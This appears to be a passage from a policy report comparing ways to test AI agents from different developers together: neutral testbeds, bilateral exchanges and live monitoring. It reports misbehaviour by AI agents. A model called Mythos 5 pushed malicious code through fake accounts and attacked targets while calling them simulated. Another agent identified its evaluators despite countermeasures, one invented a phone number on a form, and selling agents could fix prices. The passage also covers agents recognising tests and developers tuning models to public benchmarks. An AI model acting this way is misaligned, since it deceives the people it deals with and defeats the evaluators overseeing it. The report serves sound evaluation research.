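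Publication rules are easier to set in advance. Under the EU code, a signatory may not block or delay publication of an outside evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as when disclosure would materially increase the danger. It also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. A cross-developer finding concerns two companies, so the operator should notify both on the same day. If it waited for one company's review period to end before notifying the other, the delay could grow from six weeks to twelve.

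Companies could still dispute a neutral testbed's findings. AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the July incident on 23 October 2026. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Readers can at least compare the two published arguments.

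Blame is harder to assign when a failure comes from the interaction between two agents. Schroeder de Witt (2025) argues in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that interacting agents can develop behaviour that nobody could predict by studying each one alone. Suppose A's buying agent fails in 3% of episodes with a fixed reference seller, and B's selling agent fails in 4% with a fixed reference buyer. If the two failed independently, about 7% of their episodes together would contain a failure. If 30% do, most of the failures come from the combination, and each developer can truthfully say that its own agent rarely failed with the reference partner.

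The operator can report such a failure under both names without deciding who was at fault, because the problem can be fixed without settling that. In the payment-field example, either developer could fix it by having its agent ask about odd figures. Public incident reports will not help much here, since California's will combine and anonymise the cases, and a reader may not learn which two agents were involved.

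### Agents that recognise the test, and developers who prepare for it

An agent can learn a lot about who is testing it. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline, despite countermeasures. Adding agents to a test makes it more likely that at least one will recognise it, and that agent can then tell the others. If each agent has an independent 10% chance of recognising the test, at least one will do so in 19% of episodes with two agents and 57% with eight.

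Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation. That is reasonable in a test of ability, because an agent that gets an app into the store has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time. It works poorly in a test of whether an agent keeps its promises to a rival, because the agent may keep them only while it thinks someone is watching.

An agent's recognition that it is being tested can also seem to excuse bad behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated AISI's July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results with other developers' models, and recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as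 important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the setting a simulation. This advice is sound, but it doesn't help evaluators interpret good behaviour, because an agent that behaves well in a test it has recognised may still behave badly elsewhere.

Developers can prepare for a test too. Kapoor and colleagues point out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, and that leading evaluation platforms double as training platforms. An arena with public transcripts and prize money would make such preparation easy and profitable. The operator can keep some scenarios secret and compare each agent's scores on the secret and published sets. If an agent breaks 2% of its agreements in published scenarios and 9% in secret ones of similar difficulty, its developer has probably tuned it to the published set. ARIA plans to have the option of adding or retiring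 challenges every quarter, which would help if the new ones differ enough from the old.

Even a neutral simulation leaves out much of what happens in practice. Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent a few long tasks in real settings and study its logs closely. In one run, an agent submitting an app to Apple's App Store asked for help when it could not find its login details, but made up a phone number when Apple's form required one. Apple approved the app, so a pass-or-fail score would not have revealed the fake number.

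A cross-developer test could follow a few real purchases between two consenting companies' agents, with a person reading every message. It might reveal problems that no simulated market contains, such as an agent inventing a delivery address. It could not show which pairing of agents fails most often because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, chance variation across so few runs can exceed the differences between agents. A testbed would still be needed to measure failure rates.

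### Direct exchanges and monitoring of real encounters

Two other designs avoid some of these problems. In a bilateral exchange, two developers test their agents together under a private agreement. In live monitoring, companies or marketplaces record how agents from different developers interact in ordinary use.

| | Neutral testbed | Bilateral exchange | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | One agreement per developer | One per pair of developers | Consent from both agents' owners |
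| Versions | Frozen by agreement | Frozen by agreement | Current, but may change unannounced |
| Instructions | Invented, or shared in confidence | The two developers' own | Real, but often hidden from the observer |
| Pairings | A chosen sample | One pair of developers at a time | Mostly the common ones |
| Cost | The operator's funders pay | The two developers pay | No test episodes, but logs need storage and review |
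| Competition law | Lower risk if the operator filters information | Higher risk, as rivals deal directly | Depends on who sees the logs |
| Harm to outsiders | Possible if containment fails | Possible if containment fails | Already real when a failure occurs |
| Independence | Depends on funding and access | Weak, as each developer is a party | Depends on who holds the logs |
| Recognition and tuning | Likely | Likely | Much less likely |

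A bilateral exchange is the quickest to arrange, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 with their side-by-side tests. Developers can also contribute finished products and discuss unexpected results with the engineers who built the other agent. But each company holds findings that could embarrass the other, so both have a reason to be gentle. Publishing everything on a date fixed in advance would reduce that temptation. Smaller developers may never be invited, because a large rival gains little from testing with them.

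The EU code commits signatories more firmly to live monitoring than to cross-developer testing. They agree to keep gathering information about a model after its release, and they must also monitor it in any AI systems they run that are built on it. However, each developer would normally see only its own agent's side of an encounter in full. The operator of a marketplace that hosts both agents could see every message between them, but not their private reasoning or instructions.

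Monitoring shows how often failures occur in real use only if someone logs successful encounters as well as failed ones. It also can't replay a negotiation with a different seller to find the cause of a failure. Some of the worst outcomes produce no complaint from either side. When two selling agents fix a price, for example, both owners see good profits, and the customers who overpay may never learn about the agreement.
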